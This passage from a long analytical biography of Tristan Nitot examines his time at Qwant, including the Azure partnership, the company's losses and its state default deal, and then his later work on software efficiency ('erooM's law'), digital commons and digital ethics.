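In May 2019 Qwant added a third link to Microsoft. At VivaTech, a Paris trade show, the two companies announced that Qwant would use Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, to calculate its web index (Qwant, 2019). Technology Record's *Qwant will leverage Azure while maintaining its own technology and algorithm* quotes Éric Léandri, Qwant's co-founder and president, as saying the partnership would help build an "ethical and sovereign" engine. Many of Qwant's supporters were uncomfortable with the word "sovereign", but Nitot publicly defended the use of Azure within days.

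In a longer defence that June, Qwant (2019) said it owned more than 400 servers in a data centre near Paris and would keep investing in them. But buying and replacing machines was expensive, it said, and it could rent Azure's as it grew. Its image search alone would need several hundred terabytes of storage. The company also stressed that users would only be in contact with Qwant, not Microsoft.

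Nitot faced questions about Azure again in *Je cherche un moteur de recherche*, an interview that the local radio programme *La Voix Est Libre* recorded on 19 December 2019 and broadcast on the 27th. The host, who knew him from the Mozilla Europe years, was friendly. He asked whether Qwant was fighting a single search engine as Mozilla had fought a single browser, and what respecting privacy meant for a company funded by advertising. He then turned to "la question qui fâche" (the awkward question). He admitted that he was among those who held Azure against Qwant, and asked whether using a European company such as OVH had really been unthinkable.

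Qwant's published case was weakest on this point. It explained why a growing company would rent servers, but not why Qwant could not rent them from OVH, which also offered servers and storage. The promise that users dealt only with Qwant did not answer the complaint about sovereignty either. A French ministry that switched from Google to Qwant would be sending its searches to a French company that could not do without an American one. The switch might give the ministry's staff some privacy, but it would do rather little to make France more independent.

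### Managing director under a president

Nitot became managing director (*directeur général*) in September 2019, when the company was in financial trouble. Love Wellness Papa's *New president, recapitalization, search engine of the administration*, a machine translation of a French press article, gives losses of €4.7 million for 2016, €10 million for 2017 and €11.2 million for 2018. According to Rolland, Qwant lost €23.5 million in 2019 on revenue of €5.8 million. The managers who took over in 2021 told Rolland that the old company had consisted of about ten legal entities, which helped to hide the size of the losses.

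The size of Qwant's audience is also unclear. The company reported 18 billion "requests" for 2018, or about 49 million a day, while the description that Strether passed on in November 2019 gave "well over 10 million" a day. Léandri claimed 70 million unique visitors a month in May 2018, but later gave a figure of 5 million users for September 2019. A request to a server is not necessarily a search, and one person with a phone and two computers can count as three visitors, so different definitions may explain some of the gap. But the gap is too wide for the early figures to be a reliable guide to how many people used Qwant.

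In July 2019 the French press reported that Caisse des Dépôts had objected to Qwant's twenty highest salaries. In September, the month Nitot was appointed, it reported that employees blamed Léandri for a toxic atmosphere at work. Qwant had also sued a competitor who had written to members of Parliament about the search engine's technical weaknesses, and won in June 2019 on the ground of commercial disparagement.

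How much of this Nitot could have changed depends on what his title meant. Léandri remained president, although the CCNE calls Nitot "vice-president then CEO of Qwant" and English reports also used "CEO", which suggests that he was in charge. Qwant was a *société par actions simplifiée*, a common and flexible form of French company. The president legally represents such a company, and a managing director shares those powers only as far as its statutes allow. The post also existed before Nitot held it. Qwant's press kit lists François Messager as "General Manager" below Léandri, which seems to be the same job in a more modest translation.

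It is less clear how Nitot and Léandri divided the work in practice. Rolland's account of the company's past treats Léandri as its boss until 2020 and never mentions Nitot. The losses, the syndication contract and the Azure agreement all began before September 2019. Until then, Nitot was an advocate for the company and had no general authority over it. There is therefore no basis for blaming him for its accounts, though he can fairly be held to what he said in Qwant's favour.

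On 9 January 2020 Qwant announced a reorganisation to take effect on 15 January. Jean-Claude Ghinozzi, the deputy managing director for sales and marketing, became president and also took over the running of the company. Léandri became chair of a strategic and scientific committee. Qwant (2020) said that Nitot, who had been managing director for about four months, had held the post on an interim basis and would concentrate on advocacy again.

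The announcement presented all this as the next stage of a success, with strongly rising revenue, and said that Caisse des Dépôts and Axel Springer had committed to a new round of funding. Rolland describes the same events as a rescue, in which the shareholders recapitalised a struggling company and removed Léandri for good. The losses for 2019 make his version easier to believe. The public shareholder also gained more say through a new governing board, chaired by the investment director of Caisse des Dépôts's regional development bank.

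### The default on civil servants' computers

On 7 January 2020, two days before the reorganisation became public, DINUM, the French government's central digital directorate, gave the ministries' heads of IT until 30 April to make Qwant the default search engine on every computer and phone they issued to staff. The instruction, *Installation par défaut d’un moteur de recherche respectueux de la vie privée* (2020), was the biggest endorsement Qwant had yet received.

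The directorate reasoned that because search engines are free, ministries never buy them through a public tender, where officials would compare their merits. Civil servants use whichever engine is the browser's default, and some engines pay a great deal to be that default. Ministries had offered alternatives since 2016, but most people kept the default, so the state decided to change it.

DINUM compared search engines on four points:

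- whether they personalised results, which requires tracking staff and tells the engine what the administration is working on;
- whether they had an index of their own;
- whether they depended on targeted advertising;
- which country's law they were likely to favour if laws conflicted, for instance over terrorist content or the right to be forgotten.

It concluded that only Qwant had all the qualities it wanted, and said that an audit by several ministries had confirmed the technical ones. Under the instruction, staff had to be able to change the setting easily and by themselves, and Qwant would keep its special position only until another engine showed that it met the same criteria.

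DINUM warned that using several engines that all relied on one index would do little for the diversity of results. Bing was answering about two thirds of Qwant's queries when the audits ended in September 2019. Qwant could still meet the condition about the index because it only required an engine to have one, however rarely the engine used it. This leniency was defensible as support for a European index still under construction, and a strict test would probably have left the state with no European candidate. But the instruction to civil servants did not mention that most of Qwant's answers still came from Microsoft.

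Through a public institution, the state also owned part of the company whose product its ministries were now to install. Nitot was managing director when DINUM signed the instruction, but the minister for digital affairs, Cédric O, had announced the policy in May 2019, four months before Nitot's appointment. The policy took longer to put into practice, and in *Transition numérique de l'administration de l'État*, the member of parliament Jean-Charles Larsonneur asked the government how far the change had got and what the promised circular would require.

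### Departure, sale and a shared index

Nitot's return to advocacy lasted seven weeks. On 4 March 2020, he announced on Standblog that he was leaving, in a post titled "Au revoir, Qwant !". The company had expected him to stay in January, so its statements do not establish why he left. The change of management may have contributed to his departure, but the timing alone does not show that it did. Ghinozzi later appointed four new senior managers, according to Information Today's *Qwant puts new leadership team in place*.

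Qwant reduced its losses but remained short of money, and in 2021 it borrowed €8 million from the Chinese company Huawei. In April 2023 Caisse des Dépôts (2023) announced exclusive talks to sell the whole company to Synfonium, a new group in which it would hold 25 percent and the brothers Octave and Miroslaw Klaba 75 percent. The sale went through that July. The Klabas had founded OVH, which the radio host had wanted Qwant to use. Their chief executive, Olivier Abecassis, said in the French Tech Journal's *Resurrecting Qwant* that building a search engine in 2019 "was not affordable for Qwant and it never was", and that the mistake had been to hide this. Microsoft had meanwhile sharply raised the price of Bing's results. Qwant and Ecosia responded in November 2024 by forming a joint company to build a European index, beginning with the French web. By June 2025 Qwant estimated that the index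 answered nearly half of its queries in France. Qwant also complained to the competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, that Microsoft was abusing its position by tying results to advertisements and restricting Qwant's work on AI. The authority rejected the complaint on 27 November 2025 for lack of evidence. According to its *Search syndication and online advertising sectors*, Google's power in search advertising made it unlikely that Microsoft dominated syndication. Qwant got most of its revenue through Microsoft, but the authority did not consider it economically dependent because it had its own index and was offering that index for sale to others.

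On 4 June 2026 the European Parliament replaced Google with Qwant as the default search engine on its own computers. *Google Search just lost a key market to a rival* (Gangwar, 2026) reported the change, citing an internal email seen by Politico. The default applies to searches typed into the address bars of Firefox and Microsoft's Edge, according to L'Informaticien's *Le Parlement Européen change de moteur de recherche*, and users may choose another engine, as in the French ministries. The Parliament's spokesman cited privacy and less dependence on foreign suppliers, the same two reasons Nitot had been hired to promote. Qwant remains much less popular with the public. Xinhua's *La souveraineté numérique européenne* (2026) cites an estimate that it has 1.02 percent of the French search market in 2026, six years after the state made it the default for its own staff.

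## Sustainable digital work and digital ethics, 2020 to 2026

After leaving Qwant in March 2020, Nitot turned from privacy to climate change. He produces and presents *L'Octet Vert* ("The Green Byte"), a French podcast about digital technology and the climate, which Bon Pote's *Essential podcasts on the environment and climate* recommends. According to his OW2 conference profile, he also had a "quick stint" as sustainability lead at Scaleway, a French cloud company. By June 2024 he was associate director for digital commons and the Anthropocene, a name for the period in which human activity has altered the whole planet, at OCTO Technology, a consultancy that is part of Accenture. His profiles don't include dates for the start of the podcast or his time at Scaleway, so both can only be placed between March 2020 and June 2024.

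The latest dated evidence that Nitot worked at OCTO is a set of slides from 3 February 2025 with his company address. A profile from Open Source Experience, a Paris trade show, also lists him at OCTO. It gives his age as 58, so it dates from between October 2024 and October 2025. No source from 2026 confirms that he still works there. The same profile lists him as a member of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which looks after the overall design of the web. He had promoted W3C standards at Netscape. The conference organiser apidays gives his OCTO title as "Sustainable IT and Digital Commons Coach".

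### Moore, Wirth and erooM

Nitot's main proposal at OCTO is erooM's law. He presented it at OW2's conference on 12 June 2024 in *How can we run tomorrow's services on yesterday's computers?* (Nitot, 2024), where he complained that the industry threw away millions of working computers every year. The fullest version is in the slides for *Faire tourner le numérique de demain sur le matériel d'hier* (Nitot, 2025), a talk for French software testers.

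He starts from Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. The most recent one Nitot cites has 50 billion, about 21.7 million times as many. For decades this growth also made computers much faster.

Wirth's law, in Nitot's wording, says that software slows down as fast as hardware speeds up. It is named after Niklaus Wirth, who created the programming language Pascal. According to slides for ANDSI, a French association of IT directors, the idea comes from Wirth's 1995 article *A Plea for Lean Software*, and the remark itself from someone called Reiser, who thought software was slowing down even faster than hardware was improving (ANDSI, 2026).

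Nitot's evidence is that the average web page became 150 times larger in 25 years, and that the minimum memory for Windows and Office together grew 171-fold in two decades. A modern Lenovo laptop also takes five times as long to display a typed character as an Apple II from 1983. These figures support the complaint better than they support the law. Doubling every two years for two decades gives a factor of 1,024, so the memory requirement grew much more slowly than Moore's law would have allowed. The keyboard example is the strongest because it measures delay, which users notice, rather than size.

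Nitot blames the incentives of software companies. If a team with a month to spare makes its program faster, customers will stop noticing the gain when they buy their next computer. If it adds a feature instead, the program becomes slower but easier to sell, and the next computer will hide the slowdown, so the team adds the feature. Customers who keep their old computers find them slower every year and eventually replace them, although nothing has broken. Nitot cites Fairphone's estimate that 80 percent of discarded smartphones still work, though Fairphone sells long-lasting phones and has a commercial interest in the claim.

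Under erooM's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), programmers would instead make software twice as efficient every two years, and everyone would keep the hardware they have. After ten years, or five doublings, software would be 32 times as efficient, so a job that needs 32 servers today would need only one. To keep that pace, programmers would have to cut the computing their software does by about 29 percent a year.

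Financial analysts had already been using the name "Eroom's law" since 2012 for the rising cost of developing new drugs, according to the investment firm a16z. That usage is unrelated to Nitot's proposal.

OCTO Technology's *Good news*, a translation of a June 2024 article that shares Nitot's examples, argues that the time is right because Moore's law no longer makes ordinary computers much faster. It cites textbook figures showing that the performance of x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, grew by 52 percent a year between 1986 and 2003 but by only about 3.5 percent a year after 2015. At 3.5 percent a year, performance takes twenty years to double, whereas doubling every two years requires 41 percent a year. People therefore gain less from replacing a computer than they used to. The figures do not cover the graphics processors that companies use for AI, which have continued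 to improve quickly.

The article's author looks after relatives' Macs from 2011 and 2012 and finds them perfectly good for office work. A screenshot shows one running macOS Catalina, for which Apple stopped issuing security updates in 2022. A computer like that may be fast enough but unsafe to use online, and more efficient applications would not make it safer.

### Finding the expensive parts

In Nitot's method, programmers first learn to write clear code, then identify the few parts that use the most resources and optimise only those, because highly optimised code is often harder to read and maintain.

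The usual tool is a profiler, a program that measures how long each part of another program takes. Suppose a report takes 100 seconds to produce, with 90 spent looking up customers and 10 on everything else. Making the lookup ten times faster cuts the total to 19 seconds, while making everything else ten times faster cuts it only to 91. Without measuring, a programmer could easily spend a week speeding up the wrong part.

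Pierre Beyssac, co-founder of the domain-name company Gandi, profiled one of his scripts, which took five or six hours to run. He then rewrote a few pieces and added a cache, which stores results so the program does not have to compute them again. These changes cut the running time to a few minutes.

For companies with hundreds of applications, OCTO has a method called PLASMA that applies the same idea to all of them. Managers review what each application consumes and what it is worth to the business. They pay to optimise the heavy, valuable ones and prepare to retire those that consume a lot and contribute little. OCTO says a company can cut its environmental footprint to a quarter this way, but gives no calculation. Keeping computers for twelve years instead of three would cut the manufacturing part of the footprint by the same proportion.

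### Can the gains continue?

Nitot's three main examples are impressive. The last column of the table shows how long each program would have taken to improve as much if its efficiency had doubled every two years.

| Program | Before | After | Times faster | Equivalent under erooM's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyssac's script | 5–6 hours | A few minutes | 60 | 12 years |
| Training a model at OCTO | 15 hours | 10 seconds | 5,400 | 25 years |
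| Matt Parker's puzzle | 32 days | 6.7 milliseconds | 408 million | 57 years |

In the second example, OCTO consultant Aurélien Massiot audited a machine-learning program that predicted what objects were worth. Its daily training took 15 hours on only 3 megabytes of data. Massiot stored the variables in 8 bits instead of 64, which takes an eighth of the memory. He also reduced the grid search, which trains the model with every combination of settings to find the best one, by removing combinations that made no scientific sense. With five settings, a grid search needs 100,000 training runs if each setting has ten possible values, but only 243 if each has three.

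If the smaller variables made training eight times faster, the other changes must have made it another 675 times faster. Most of the improvement probably came from eliminating useless work. That is an excellent reason to audit a program once, but developers can't remove the same useless combinations again two years later, and a program that takes ten seconds a day has little running time left to cut.

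The example of Matt Parker, a mathematician and comedian, is better evidence for repeated gains. An admirer rewrote his program to run in 15 minutes instead of 32 days, and other people then got it down to 6 seconds, 1 second and finally 6.7 milliseconds. But they were working on a fixed problem for the challenge, whereas a commercial program keeps getting new features and somebody has to pay for each hour of optimisation.

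None of the examples covers a whole company either. To reach a factor of 32, a company would have to eliminate 97 percent of the computing its current software does. If one program uses 5 percent of the company's servers, making it 5,400 times faster frees just under 5 percent of them.

OCTO Technology replies that waste exists at every level of a company's systems, and that some programs use hundreds or thousands of times more computing than they should. If those programs account for much of the load, the first one or two doublings are plausible. It also argues that Moore's law depended partly on a decision, since Intel had to keep investing in research and factories to make it come true. Companies could likewise decide to invest in optimisation.

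The comparison with Intel leaves out who earns the money. Intel could sell each new generation of chips, but a company that makes a phone app faster does not get paid when its users keep their phones for another two years. An IT department that pays for both its programmers and its servers has a better reason to optimise. Nitot aims his slides at IT departments, which are also OCTO's potential customers.

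### What happens to the freed computing power

Nitot says he wants people to use the freed computing power for new things. His slides present this as an advantage, because the industry could keep innovating as it did under Moore's law, but without replacing its machines. Critics of efficiency measures would call this a rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become more efficient. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft described a version of this in 1997, in a remark quoted by ANDSI, when he compared software to a gas that expands to fill its container.

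A company with 32 servers could halve the load of its existing software and fill the 16 freed servers with new programs. If it did this every two years, it would do 32 times as much useful work after a decade on the same 32 servers. It would have avoided buying hundreds more, which is what Nitot cares about most, but its electricity bill would be about the same as at the start. It would also have to make the new programs twice as efficient every two years, which would be harder if they were already well written.

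Efficiency alone would not stop the company from buying a 33rd server if one of the new programs became popular. The company would also need a separate rule or a fixed hardware budget. Nitot's proposal includes keeping the hardware, but OCTO also tells IT departments that they can spend their savings on new projects, which could easily create demand for more machines.

### Manufacturing and electricity

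The case for keeping old hardware depends on how much damage manufacturing does. Nitot uses estimates from iNum2020, a January 2021 study that attributes 83 percent of the greenhouse gas emissions of digital technology in France to manufacturing and 17 percent to use. It attributes only 41 percent of the energy consumption to manufacturing. The shares differ largely because most French electricity comes from nuclear power, which emits little carbon dioxide, while factories abroad often use coal.

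Official estimates have moved away from his figure. ADEME, the French environment agency, and the telecoms regulator Arcep attributed 78 percent of the digital carbon footprint in 2020 to manufacturing and 16 percent to data centres. In January 2025 ADEME's update for 2022 put data centres at 46 percent, mainly because it included centres abroad that serve French users. Many of those use electricity that causes more emissions than France's, so using equipment now accounts for more of the footprint than Nitot's 17 percent. He was still showing the older estimate a few weeks after the update.

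Whether to keep an old server depends on the emissions from the local electricity supply. Suppose that making a new server emits 1,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and that it uses 1,000 fewer kilowatt-hours a year than the old one. In a country where a kilowatt-hour causes 50 grams of emissions, the new server saves 50 kilograms a year and takes twenty years to offset the emissions from making it. Where a kilowatt-hour causes 700 grams, it takes less than a year and a half. Nitot's advice is therefore much better for an office computer in France than for a busy data centre that runs on coal. Optimising the software makes sense in both places, because it saves electricity on any machine.

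Bonamy, Boudinet and colleagues (2020), who work on the environmental effects of computing in French public research, independently support the link between software and discarded hardware. They argue that software determines which hardware a service needs and how long that hardware lasts. French law has also adopted the general idea. A law of November 2021 required two regulators, Arcep and Arcom, to write guidance on designing digital services with less environmental impact. They produced the *Référentiel général de l'écoconception des services numériques* (2024) with ADEME's help. The guidance is not binding, so companies do not have to double the efficiency of their software.

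### Digital commons

The other half of Nitot's work at OCTO concerned digital commons, which FOSDEM's *Digital Commons as Pillars of Digital Sovereignty in Europe* defines as open, shared digital resources that communities maintain and govern. Free software is not always a commons, because a company can publish its code under a free licence and still make every decision about it alone. In a commons, the people who depend on the software help maintain it and have a say in its future.

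At the June 2024 conference where he spoke about old computers, Nitot also gave a talk with Virgile Deville on how governments could support open-source software. Deville advised DINUM on its programmes for digital commons, according to OW2's *Virgile Deville* (2024). *European governments embracing digital commons for their sovereign suites* (Nitot and Deville, 2024) covered a set of open-source office tools for civil servants. France and Germany had announced on 7 February that they would work together on these tools.

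The French version, La Suite, launched in 2023, according to DINUM (2024). The German version, openDesk, comes from a public body called ZenDiS, according to Open Source Experience's *The Sovereign Digital Workspace*. The French tools include a messaging service based on Matrix, an open standard that, like email, lets people on different servers write to one another. A ministry can therefore run its own server and still exchange messages with another.

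Such software has a funding problem. If Matrix has a security flaw, every organisation that uses it benefits from the repair, so each would prefer somebody else to do the work. A state that only downloads the software saves money at first but relies on maintainers it does not support. Nitot and Deville argued that public bodies should help finance and maintain the projects they use. The summary of their talk describes this as what "we" intend to do. That fits Deville's work for DINUM, but Nitot's own part in the government's plans is unclear.

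Deville later suggested going further, with public bodies publishing software for businesses to reuse and improve. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands also founded a joint body to invest in digital commons, as *Italy, France, Germany and Netherlands launch EU consortium* reports. This lets governments depend less on foreign suppliers without each building everything alone. But a government that pays for most of a project can come to dominate it, making it closer to state software with a free licence than to a commons. Others could still copy the code and continue without the government if they had the money.

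Digital commons could also help with erooM's law. Making a widely used free library more efficient can benefit every program that uses it, and nobody has to pay for the same improvement twice. Nitot planned to publish the erooM method as open source, with a list of optimisation tools that IT departments in France and abroad could use.

### The ethics committee and AI

The CCNE lists Nitot as a member of the pilot digital ethics committee, which began work in December 2019. A decree of May 2024 made the committee permanent. The CCNE gives no dates for his membership, but its page refers to his jobs at Qwant in the past tense, so the text dates from 2020 or later. Nitot's slides of February 2025 still list a national digital ethics committee among his institutions, but do not make clear whether he had a seat on the permanent one.

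The pilot committee published opinions on chatbots in 2021 and on generative AI in 2023. These were collective texts, so they are not evidence of Nitot's personal views.

He has said little about AI under his own name, and what he has said concerns efficiency. On 3 December 2024 he was Duez's guest on *Green IO*, a podcast about sustainable computing. According to the description Nitot shared on the social network Mastodon, the episode covered whether using AI to optimise software was worth the cost, but the description does not give his answer. The question matters to his proposal because OCTO blames the neglect of optimisation on the high cost of programmers' time. His other contribution is Massiot's example from the February 2025 slides, which involves a small prediction model and has little bearing on the large models behind chatbots.
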